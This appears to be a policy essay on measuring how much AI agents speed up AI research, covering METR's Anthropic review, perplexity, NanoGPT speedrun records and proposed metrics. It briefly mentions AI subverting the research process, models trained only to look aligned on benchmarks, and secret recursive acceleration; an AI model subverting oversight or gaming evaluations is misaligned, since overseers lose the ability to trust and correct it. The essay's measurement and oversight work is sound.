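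Training compute was already growing quickly, so it could explain an acceleration only by growing even faster. If it used to quadruple every year and produced half of a company's 15 points of annual progress, then doubling the pace through compute alone would require 22.5 points from it instead of 7.5. That would take three quadruplings a year, or a 64-fold increase. METR could not have missed such a change in the internal records it had, so its confidence on this point is believable even though readers can't see the data. The same reasoning resolves Todd's worry about a single large training run.

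**Other inputs.** The elimination is weakest here. Researchers also use computing power to run experiments, and that can grow faster without any change in the size of the final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's elimination leaves out this input. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

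Here labour includes the work of both people and AI. If AI multiplies labour by some factor, a sensible company will buy more computing power to test the extra ideas. If the price of computing power stays constant, the best response is to increase computing power by the same factor. The credit is then split between the two inputs in proportion to their exponents, 55 to 45. Of METR's 80%, 44 percentage points go to AI and 36 to computing power.

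Some of METR's interviews support this picture. Tadepalli quotes one researcher who is "no longer bottlenecked on code" and is held back only by ideas and compute. But Tadepalli's figures rest on what a sensible company would have done, since there is no public data on Anthropic's experiment compute. He also acknowledges that the price of extra compute probably rises, because a company must buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. By his calculation, AI would get the full 80% only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of compute.

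A deeper problem is that this division of credit depends on why Anthropic bought the additional computing power. In Tadepalli's account, it did so because AI had made the computing power worth having. Without AI, the company would then have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments, so AI would have caused the whole 80%. But if growing revenue or competition would have led Anthropic to buy the chips anyway, the 36 points should be credited to computing power.

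His calculation is useful for a different question, how much AI would speed up progress if experiment compute were limited. In his model, if AI multiplies labour by 1.67, progress is 1.67 times as fast when compute grows to match, but only 1.33 times as fast when compute stays fixed. He therefore thinks the result favours regulations that restrict R&D compute.

The same ambiguity affects the analysis by Imas and Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. Some of a laboratory's spending pays for running agents, and if those agents speed up research, the gain can be attributed to both spending and AI. The shares attributed to each therefore can't simply be added up to 100%.

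Earlier research is another possible cause, and it is hard to see in a single year's accounts. A method that a team began to develop in 2024 may produce results only in 2026. OpenAI's models also improved much faster in 2026 by one of the company's own measures, but OpenAI attributes this "mostly to the outcomes of long term research and compute investments", and only in smaller part to automation. The measure covers only pretraining, and Anthropic may have gained more from AI. Still, OpenAI had full access to its own records, and it attributed most of an acceleration in the same year to causes that METR considers secondary at Anthropic.

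The acceleration began in late 2025, when agents were doing little of the work at Anthropic or OpenAI, judging by figures from early 2026. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February, and the median OpenAI researcher used $14 worth of tokens a day in late March. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part at first. But if the pace was already almost twice the old rate in early 2026 and is about twice the old rate now, the effect of those other causes must have shrunk as AI's contribution grew to replace it.

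Alternatively, the pace may have kept rising, with AI's contribution adding to theirs. METR did see signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, and lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too low. Quarterly figures for the index might show which account is right, although each quarter would include only one or two models.

Staff reports are of little help in estimating the size of the speedup. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold gain that employees reported in October was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the company's pace of progress closely followed such reports, the trend should have bent sharply upwards a second time. However, METR's range for the current pace goes no higher than three times the historical rate.

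The process of elimination therefore supports the 80% figure less firmly than it supports a weaker conclusion, that growth in training runs didn't cause the acceleration and AI is probably a substantial cause. How substantial depends on experiment compute and the delayed results of earlier research, neither of which the public can check. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's table of what it could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He promises a report with the company's own analysis.

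### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

AI that speeds up research produces better AI, which may speed up research further. Whether this loop gains strength or dies down depends on how quickly research gets harder. A simple version of a model that economists use is

pace of progress = research effort ÷ difficulty

where effort combines people, agents and experiments, and difficulty rises with each gain. Suppose that effort triples every year and that 15 points of progress make further progress three times as hard. The pace then stays at 15 points a year. Now agents double the effort in a single step. The pace jumps to 30 points, but difficulty also starts to rise faster, and it overtakes the growth in effort. After six months the pace is down to 1.4 times the old rate, and after a year to 1.2 times. To keep it at double, effort would have to grow ninefold every year instead of threefold.

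A one-off improvement therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. This could explain the puzzle about timing, since whatever sped up Anthropic's progress in late 2025 could have faded this way while the use of AI kept growing. It also means that AI's contribution must keep growing to sustain a doubled pace for a long time, unless research gets harder more slowly than the example assumes.

METR found no sign of strongly diminishing returns, and no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, so it concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi goes much further, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than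 a year away. METR's findings don't establish that, because staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and people limit the speed of any loop in which they still do the essential parts.

### Predicting text as a measure of pace

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure of progress, which doesn't use benchmarks at all. Perplexity measures how well a base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining, predicts text that was not in its training data. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of N tokens,

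log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token, given the text before it)

A lower figure means better predictions. The post on the proposal from OpenAI gives figures for several models on the company's internal codebase. The right-hand column of the table assumes natural logarithms and converts each figure into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token.

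| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that produced new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki argues that major new abilities have emerged from better prediction, while benchmarks go out of date. Tests that suited GPT-2 were useless by the time of GPT-4. He also believes that pretraining research could see a flood of discoveries as soon as 2027, similar to the run of answers to open mathematical problems that began after OpenAI moved to the model at 0.76. He thinks the usual focus on how much of the research AI does misses this important possibility. A measure of the pace would register the discoveries, whoever made them. He would like companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not to pass them until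 they can monitor their models better.

The most serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in his thezvi post on the proposal that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. The later model is far more capable because it learned to reason in later stages of training. In late 2025, an observer with only the perplexity chart would have concluded that OpenAI was barely making progress. The flat stretch also makes a poor baseline, because dividing the improvement in 2026 by a slope close to zero gives an enormous acceleration from which one can learn very little about the company's research as a whole.

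Scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two models might assign the same total probability to a document, giving each a total loss of 800. If one model's tokenizer splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, the first model has a log-perplexity of 0.8 and the second has 1.0. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would have become about 1.01, a shift larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the flat stretch could then be an artefact that hides real progress.

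Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens removes this problem. Microsoft avoided it another way. Its MAI-2 Base model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and with OpenAI's permission the company tested the model on the same data and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to thezvi. Other companies use different tokenizers and can't read OpenAI's code.

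The choice of text also affects the result. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it gets no better at anything else, and OpenAI acknowledges that companies train on different mixtures of data. If the sample contains code that OpenAI's own agents wrote, newer OpenAI models may predict it especially well because similar models produced it.

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some tokens can't be predicted with certainty, and the lowest achievable value is unknown. If that value is 0.6, a drop from 1.0 to 0.9 removes a quarter of the avoidable loss, while a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half. A steady decline in log-perplexity would then understate the later improvements in prediction.

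Even a perfect version of the measure would show only the pace of progress, not what caused it. In his post, Pachocki attributes the improvement in 2026 mostly to people and computing power, and says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Both statements come from knowledge of how the company built the models, which the chart doesn't contain.

### A public record of who did what

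Attributing progress is difficult even when every step is public. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of predictive performance as fast as possible on eight processors. Each record comes with its code and usually a description of the idea. An April 2026 METR note examines 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

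Claude Code helped classify each record by how original the idea was and where it came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the competition 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total 31-fold gain. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21-fold of that gain. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. Agents may therefore be able to contribute a great deal without deep ideas.

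Four records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent. The agents improved the code that runs on the processors, the way work is divided among them, and the training schedule. One agent, Station, also noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. By the note's standards, none of the four ideas was deep, but most of the recent human ideas weren't either, and four records are too few to compare agents with people.

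The four records also don't show how much agents sped up the competition. Each also credits a person, and nobody knows how closely that person directed the agent. There is survivorship bias too, because only successful attempts are listed. An agent that found one improvement after 1,000 failed runs looks the same as a person who found one after ten. People were also setting new records every week or two, so someone might soon have found the same improvement without an agent.

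Contamination is another problem. Models learn from public code and papers, so an agent may be repeating an idea it has read. METR suggests starting agents from a chosen point in the competition's history and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. This would provide the human comparison that laboratory data lack, but the agents may have seen the later records in training. Starting them from the latest record prevents the most direct copying, though there would be no human results to compare with yet.

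Success on a small model may not carry over to a large one either, although some ideas do. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, later helped train large models such as Kimi K2. A laboratory could keep the same kind of record for its own training recipe, including failed attempts and the computing power each attempt used. It would then know which changes in its latest model came from agents and how much computing power it took to find them.

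## What a more reliable measure would need

Other fields have solved versions of several of these problems. Statistical offices correct spending for changes in prices, and epidemiologists correct disease counts for tests that sometimes give the wrong result. A laboratory could apply such methods to its agents within a few months at modest cost. Measuring how much agents speed up whole research projects would take longer and might not work.

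### The same tasks at constant prices

To measure inflation, a statistical office prices the same basket of goods every month. A laboratory could do this with research tasks. It would choose perhaps 100 tasks from its past work, run every model its researchers use on all of them, and record the average cost. It could then convert spending into an amount of work:

work = sum over models of (spending on the model ÷ cost of a reference task on that model)

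In an invented example, a researcher uses model A in July. By October, A's price has halved and the researcher does most of their work with a newer model, B.

| | Model A, July | Model A, October | Model B, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $4 | $2 | $8 |
| Tokens per reference task | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.5 million |
| Cost of a reference task | $4 | $2 | $12 |
| Researcher's daily spending | $160 | $40 | $600 |
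| Work, in reference tasks | 40 | 20 | 50 |

Daily spending rises fourfold, from $160 to $640, and token use rises about 2.4-fold, but the amount of work rises only 1.75-fold, from 40 reference tasks to 70. Valuing October's tokens at July prices, with B at $8 in both months, would overstate the growth in work even more, putting October at $680. This method corrects for the price cut on A but not for B's higher price and longer reasoning.

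Token use varies a lot between runs of the same task, so each model should attempt each task several times. The index would still be cheap to produce. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $6,000 for model B, less than a researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile used in one day in August.

A fixed basket of tasks becomes outdated. If researchers now give agents very different tasks, the cost of the old tasks is a poor guide to the cost of the new ones. Statistical offices periodically replace part of their basket and price the old and new items together once so that they can join the two series. A laboratory would have to update its basket more often because its work changes faster than people's shopping habits.

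### Cost per accepted result

The index counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. METR's July 2026 note on measuring agents describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. At a laboratory, the cost should include the time people spend checking:

cost per accepted result = (agent cost + checking cost) ÷ share of results accepted

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of model A's results and 80% of model B's, and each check takes 20 minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $50. At October prices, an attempt costs $2 with A and $12 with B. Including the check, an accepted result costs (2 + 50) / 0.4 = $130 with A and (12 + 50) / 0.8 = $77.50 with B. Without the cost of checking, A would have looked cheaper, at $5 per accepted result compared with $15 for B.

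METR adds that the calculation should include every cost, such as the computing power for experiments. An agent that reaches its answer through ten large test runs may spend little on tokens but much more on computing power.

The measurement depends on who accepts the work and by what standard. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A team in a hurry might have accepted much of the same work. To keep the standard steady, a laboratory could have people outside the team judge a sample of results. It could also wait a month before counting a result as accepted, so that mistakes have time to appear.

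Dividing by the success rate also assumes that a failed task has the same chance of success on the next attempt. The agent cannot solve some tasks however often it tries, so the laboratory should also publish the share of tasks that no attempt solved.

### People and agents on equal budgets

Cost per result doesn't show whether a person could have done the work for less. METR's note compares agents with people by plotting the score each reaches against the money spent. The table gives invented scores for the task of making a training program faster.

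| Budget | Speed-up by the agent | Speed-up by a person |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| $1,000 | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| $4,000 | 2.3 times | 2.0 times |
| $8,000 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| $20,000 | 2.6 times | 3.5 times |

The expenditure horizon, METR's term for the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person, is $8,000 here. One can also compare the cost of reaching the same score. Making the program twice as fast costs $4,000 with a person and $1,000 with the agent, so the agent costs a quarter as much. METR thinks most tasks today follow this pattern, with agents ahead on small budgets and people ahead on large ones.

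Unlike the agent-workday, this comparison doesn't assume that an hour of an agent's time is comparable to an hour of a person's. It also helps a laboratory decide where to spend its next dollar. But the horizon becomes unstable if the two curves are almost parallel, and it has no finite value once agents outscore people at every budget. The ratio of costs at a fixed score can still be used then.

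Measuring the human curve is expensive because skilled people have to work on the same task for days, but a laboratory could probably afford it for a few dozen tasks. Both the people and the agent should know their budget in advance, since someone with a week starts differently from someone with a day. Most of the laboratory's researchers use agents anyway, so the most relevant curve may be the one for a person and an agent working together. METR's note allows for this but warns that several of the human comparisons lose their meaning if the pair beats a person alone at every budget.

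### Sampling work that agents never receive

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. To include the rest, a laboratory could contact randomly chosen researchers at random times, ask what they are working on, and recover the code and data as they stood when that task began. The researcher carries on as usual, and an agent later attempts the same task from the same starting point. A reviewer then grades both results without knowing which is which.

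Suppose the laboratory samples 100 tasks. Researchers had given 40 of them to agents, which succeeded at 20. When agents are tested on the other 60, they succeed at 6. The success rate on delegated tasks is 50%, but the rate for the whole sample is 26%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Repeating this every few months would show whether agents were becoming able to do more of the work or researchers were only choosing tasks more carefully.

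Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks could help check that the sample covers the full range of research work. Epoch suggests using the list to classify usage logs and to ask researchers how much AI helps with each task. A sample of 100 would average fewer than two examples per task, so reporting results by phase of research is more realistic.

Sampling at random times favours long tasks. A 20-hour task is 20 times as likely to be in progress as a one-hour task, so the result measures the share of staff time rather than the share of tasks. Either measure is acceptable if the laboratory states which it used. The method also misses anything agents do while no staff are working on the task, so measuring that work requires a separate sample of agent sessions.

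Since nobody has to work by hand, this design avoids the refusals that damaged METR's second trial. But it measures what agents could do alone, which can differ greatly from how much they help. Some work also can't be replayed. An agent can't re-enter a meeting where a team decided to abandon a project, and it may fail at an analysis because it lacks something the researcher heard over lunch.

### A frozen set, with the unknowns left in

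A laboratory should keep part of this sample unchanged and run every new model on it with the same budget. Any rise in the score then comes from the agents and their tools, because the mix of tasks can't change. The same tasks could serve as the basket for the price index.

Solutions to old tasks usually end up in the company's codebase, where later models may see them in training. The company could exclude those files from training data, or compare each model's score on old tasks with its score on similar tasks done after its training data ended. A much higher score on the old tasks would suggest that the model had seen the answers.

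Results should appear separately for each level of difficulty, with unclear outcomes shown as a range. Suppose that in March agents succeed at 30 of 100 long tasks and fail at 50, with 20 unclear. In October they succeed at 52 of 100 similar tasks and fail at 36, with 12 unclear. The success rate is then 30% to 50% in March and 52% to 64% in October, so it certainly rose for these tasks, by between 2 and 34 percentage points. Asking researchers what became of a random sample of the unclear cases would narrow the range considerably.

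### Correcting a rater for known errors

Models do most of the rating at both OpenAI and Anthropic. To measure how often the models are wrong, a checker can judge a random sample of sessions without seeing the model's verdict, the date or which agent did the work. Comparing the two sets of verdicts gives the model's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes it rates as successes, and its specificity, which is the share of real failures it rates as failures.

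The observed success rate combines real successes that the model recognises with failures that it mistakes for successes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The next table applies this to the rates that OpenAI published in November, with an invented sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 90%.

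| Estimated human time | Month | Published rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | March | 23% | 17% |
| Two to four hours | October | 46% | 48% |
| Four to eight hours | March | 13% | 4% |
| Four to eight hours | October | 35% | 33% |

With these error rates, October's figures would hardly change, but most of March's recorded successes on the longest tasks would be rater errors. The true success rate on those tasks would have risen about eightfold, not the published under threefold. A fairly good rater can therefore hide much of an improvement that starts from a low success rate.

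The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If checkers examine 100 real failures and the model rated 90 of them correctly, specificity has a margin of error of about six points. That uncertainty alone would put March's rate for the longest tasks anywhere from zero to 11%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, the formula divides by a number near zero, and no correction can make the ratings useful because the rater is close to guessing.

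Two people could each check 200 sessions in a total of about 200 hours, at half an hour per session. The laboratory would need to repeat this regularly, because error rates change when agents take on new kinds of work or a new model does the rating. The checkers also make mistakes, and how often they disagree gives some idea of how many. Anthropic could correct its share of work at AL4 in the same way, but correcting the whole distribution would require an error rate for every pair of levels.

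### Experiments on whole projects

Measuring uplift requires comparing teams that have agents with teams that have none or worse ones, so even a perfect success rate wouldn't measure it. METR's trials compared individual tasks, but finishing tasks faster may not make the whole project faster. A laboratory could instead randomly assign agent access to whole projects or teams.

Few researchers would give up agents for months, so a realistic trial would delay access to something new, such as the latest model or a larger token budget. With 12 teams, for example, three more could be chosen at random each month to receive the new model until all 12 have it. For the first three months, some teams would have the new model and others wouldn't, so they could be compared within each month. He and colleagues' study of software developers used the same kind of comparison, but in this trial a lottery would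 decide when each team starts.

The trial measures the gain from the new model over the old one. The average team waits six weeks for a better tool, which is a drawback for a company competing with others. A team that badly wants the new model may also find a way to use it early.

The best outcome to count is probably ideas that survive into a core training run, because the rest of the research is meant to produce them. A laboratory could count them by keeping a register like the NanoGPT speedrun's, but entering each idea as soon as someone proposes it.

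OpenAI has collected a rough version of this from its specialists' memories. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people. Researchers in safety and in later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Some pretraining researchers had developed solutions jointly with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. These accounts come closer to measuring research progress than any count of tokens. But people may forget where an idea came from, or prefer to think it was theirs, and a register written at the time would reduce both problems.

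Adopted ideas also differ in value. To estimate the value of each one, the laboratory could retrain a smaller model without it and measure how much worse the model performs. This would take a lot of computing power, and ideas that work only in combination would be hard to score.

The record also has to include each team's computing power. Teams waiting for the new model might lose some of theirs to teams that already have it, which would make the model seem more useful than it is. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August, when other work took up most of the computing power that Astra lost. Fixing each team's computing power would isolate the effect of the agents, while letting it vary would measure the combined effect of better agents and the extra experiments they make worthwhile. The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration is partly about which of these effects to measure.

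**Too few projects.** Research projects vary enormously in length and success, which makes moderate effects hard to detect. With n projects in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of about

e^(2.8 × σ × √(2/n))

where σ is the spread of project lengths, measured on a logarithmic scale. If similar projects typically differ by a factor of about two (σ = 0.8), a trial with 20 projects in each group can reliably detect only a doubling in speed. Detecting a speed-up of 1.3 times would take almost 150 projects in each group, probably more than most laboratories could compare. Measuring the same teams before and after they get the new model helps, because it removes lasting differences between teams.

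If a trial gives a new model to some teams at a laboratory while others wait, spillover between the teams can make it underestimate the speed-up. The teams share code, so when an agent on one team repairs the system that launches experiments, every other team benefits. Suppose the model makes teams that have it 1.5 times as fast, and their improvements to shared tools make the waiting teams 1.2 times as fast. The trial would find a speed-up of only 1.25 (1.5 ÷ 1.2). Giving the model to whole groups of teams that share code would reduce this error, but would leave even fewer units to compare.

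An idea may take many months to reach a core run, and by then the company will have replaced the model in the trial. Some outcomes, such as whether the idea still works in a larger test, arrive sooner but are less certain to matter.

Whatever the study design, the laboratory should write down its main outcome and analysis before it sees the data, and give a copy of the plan to someone outside the laboratory. If it tests ten unrelated measures on agents that have no effect, and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive on each, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. The choice of analysis can also change the main result, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic shows. Writing a plan takes almost no effort. The plan can go out of date if the tools change during the study, but the laboratory can publish dated amendments.

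### Proposals from GovAI and CSET

Two policy research organisations have proposed broader sets of measures. In a March 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and single out eleven in their recommendations. The table groups the metrics they recommend to companies.

| What a company would learn | Easier metrics | Metrics that take more effort |
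|---|---|---|
| Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research | Tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys | Trials comparing people and AI |
| How automation affects oversight | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, researchers' use of time, lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Incidents in which AI subverts the research process, later reviews of how well oversight worked |
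| How far automation has gone | Number of researchers, distribution of computing power, capital's share of research spending | Researchers' use of time |

They rate time allocation as feasible for studying oversight but harder than the alternatives for measuring automation. Time allocation data would also supply the weights needed for any figure for AI's share of the work. They suggest that outside organisations build the time-tracking software and estimate headcount and computing use from public sources.

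Most of these metrics can't measure uplift. Capital's share of spending, for example, would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. The metrics' strength is that they cover oversight, which the usage and success figures mostly don't measure. Chan and colleagues focus on the gap between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. For example, they would be concerned if AI's use in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work both rose.

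Anthropic has published one of these metrics, the distribution of computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026. One week is a short sample, and a large training run that started or ended that week could have changed the share a lot even if the company's priorities had not changed.

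The January report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives less detail on measurement but more attention to access. Toner and colleagues divide the useful indicators into broad measures of AI capability, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of automation inside companies. They recommend collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. Signs from inside companies matter most for the danger they describe, which is that research could speed up greatly in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. They found that the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't focus on such indicators, and that policymakers have several ways to change this.

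### What companies had adopted by December 2026

In September, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. These would be part of a system of compatible national and international standards that, in its view, the United States should lead. Anthropic promised its outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and wants them to verify safety practices and report incidents.

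Pachocki's proposed limits on development would go further. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he wants an industry standard to set them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea.

Adoption has been much more modest. Epoch's work is the closest to a shared standard, since OpenAI sorts tokens by Epoch's phases and Anthropic rates work on Epoch's scale. But because the two companies use different parts of it, nobody can compare their results. OpenAI's own results from before and after its November change of method aren't comparable either. Naam urges Anthropic to follow OpenAI and Google DeepMind in what he calls a transparency "race to the top".

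thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the laboratories also agreed, in the White House accord of September, to establish standards and best practices for safety. The accord is voluntary, and by December it did not appear to have produced a common method for measuring agents' contribution to research. In its November update, OpenAI was still arguing that laboratories should have to report such indicators, which suggests that no law yet required it.

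Governments would also need people who can judge the reports. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI. Under the proposal, the center would also help lead a consortium on verification technology.

### Trade secrets

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it helps competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's report. If faster progress is itself dangerous, helping competitors is a safety concern as well as a commercial one.

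The objection is much stronger for some facts than for others. A description of the method that made training more efficient could help a rival directly, while the share of sampled tasks that agents complete, or a classifier's error rate, would help very little. Pachocki thought even his perplexity figures, which show competitors where OpenAI stands, were worth publishing because the industry urgently needs shared safety measures.

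For more sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry totals. When few companies report, totals give them little confidentiality. If there are three, for example, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. A total could also hide one company's sharp acceleration while the others stood still.

Outside evaluators can see the details and publish only their conclusions. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A second group with the same access could show how much the conclusions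 depend on the evaluator.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that confidential review is enough. She argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't examine. The same problems affect claims about research speed. An auditor asked to confirm that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks would first have to decide what counts as a task and when a researcher's comment counts as an intervention. So companies should publish their definitions and methods in full, even when the results stay confidential.

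Outside access is valuable even before those standards exist. After seeing non-public material, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support a conclusion, even though METR agreed with it.

### Burden and gaming

Companies may also object that these measures take researchers away from their work. Checking the raters, pricing the reference tasks and grading a sample of 100 tasks might take a few hundred hours a quarter, less than one full-time job. That is a small expense at a company where the median researcher uses $2,400 worth of tokens a day. Project trials are far more burdensome, mainly because teams have to wait for better tools, and a small developer might never have enough projects to run one. It would be reasonable to require only the first three measures, and only from the largest companies.

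Gaming is harder to prevent. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A company could train its agents on tasks like those in the frozen set, or relax its standard for accepting their work. Evaluators would also need to check for both exaggeration and understatement. Rapid automation impresses investors, so a company may want to overstate it, but a company close to a safety threshold, or to a limit like Pachocki's, has a reason to understate it.

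Random sampling makes a measure harder to game if an outsider draws the sample and the company can't predict which tasks it will include. Using several measures that respond differently to the same trick also helps. For example, accepting poor work lowers the cost per accepted result, but teams should later discard more results, and fewer of the ideas would make it into a core training run.
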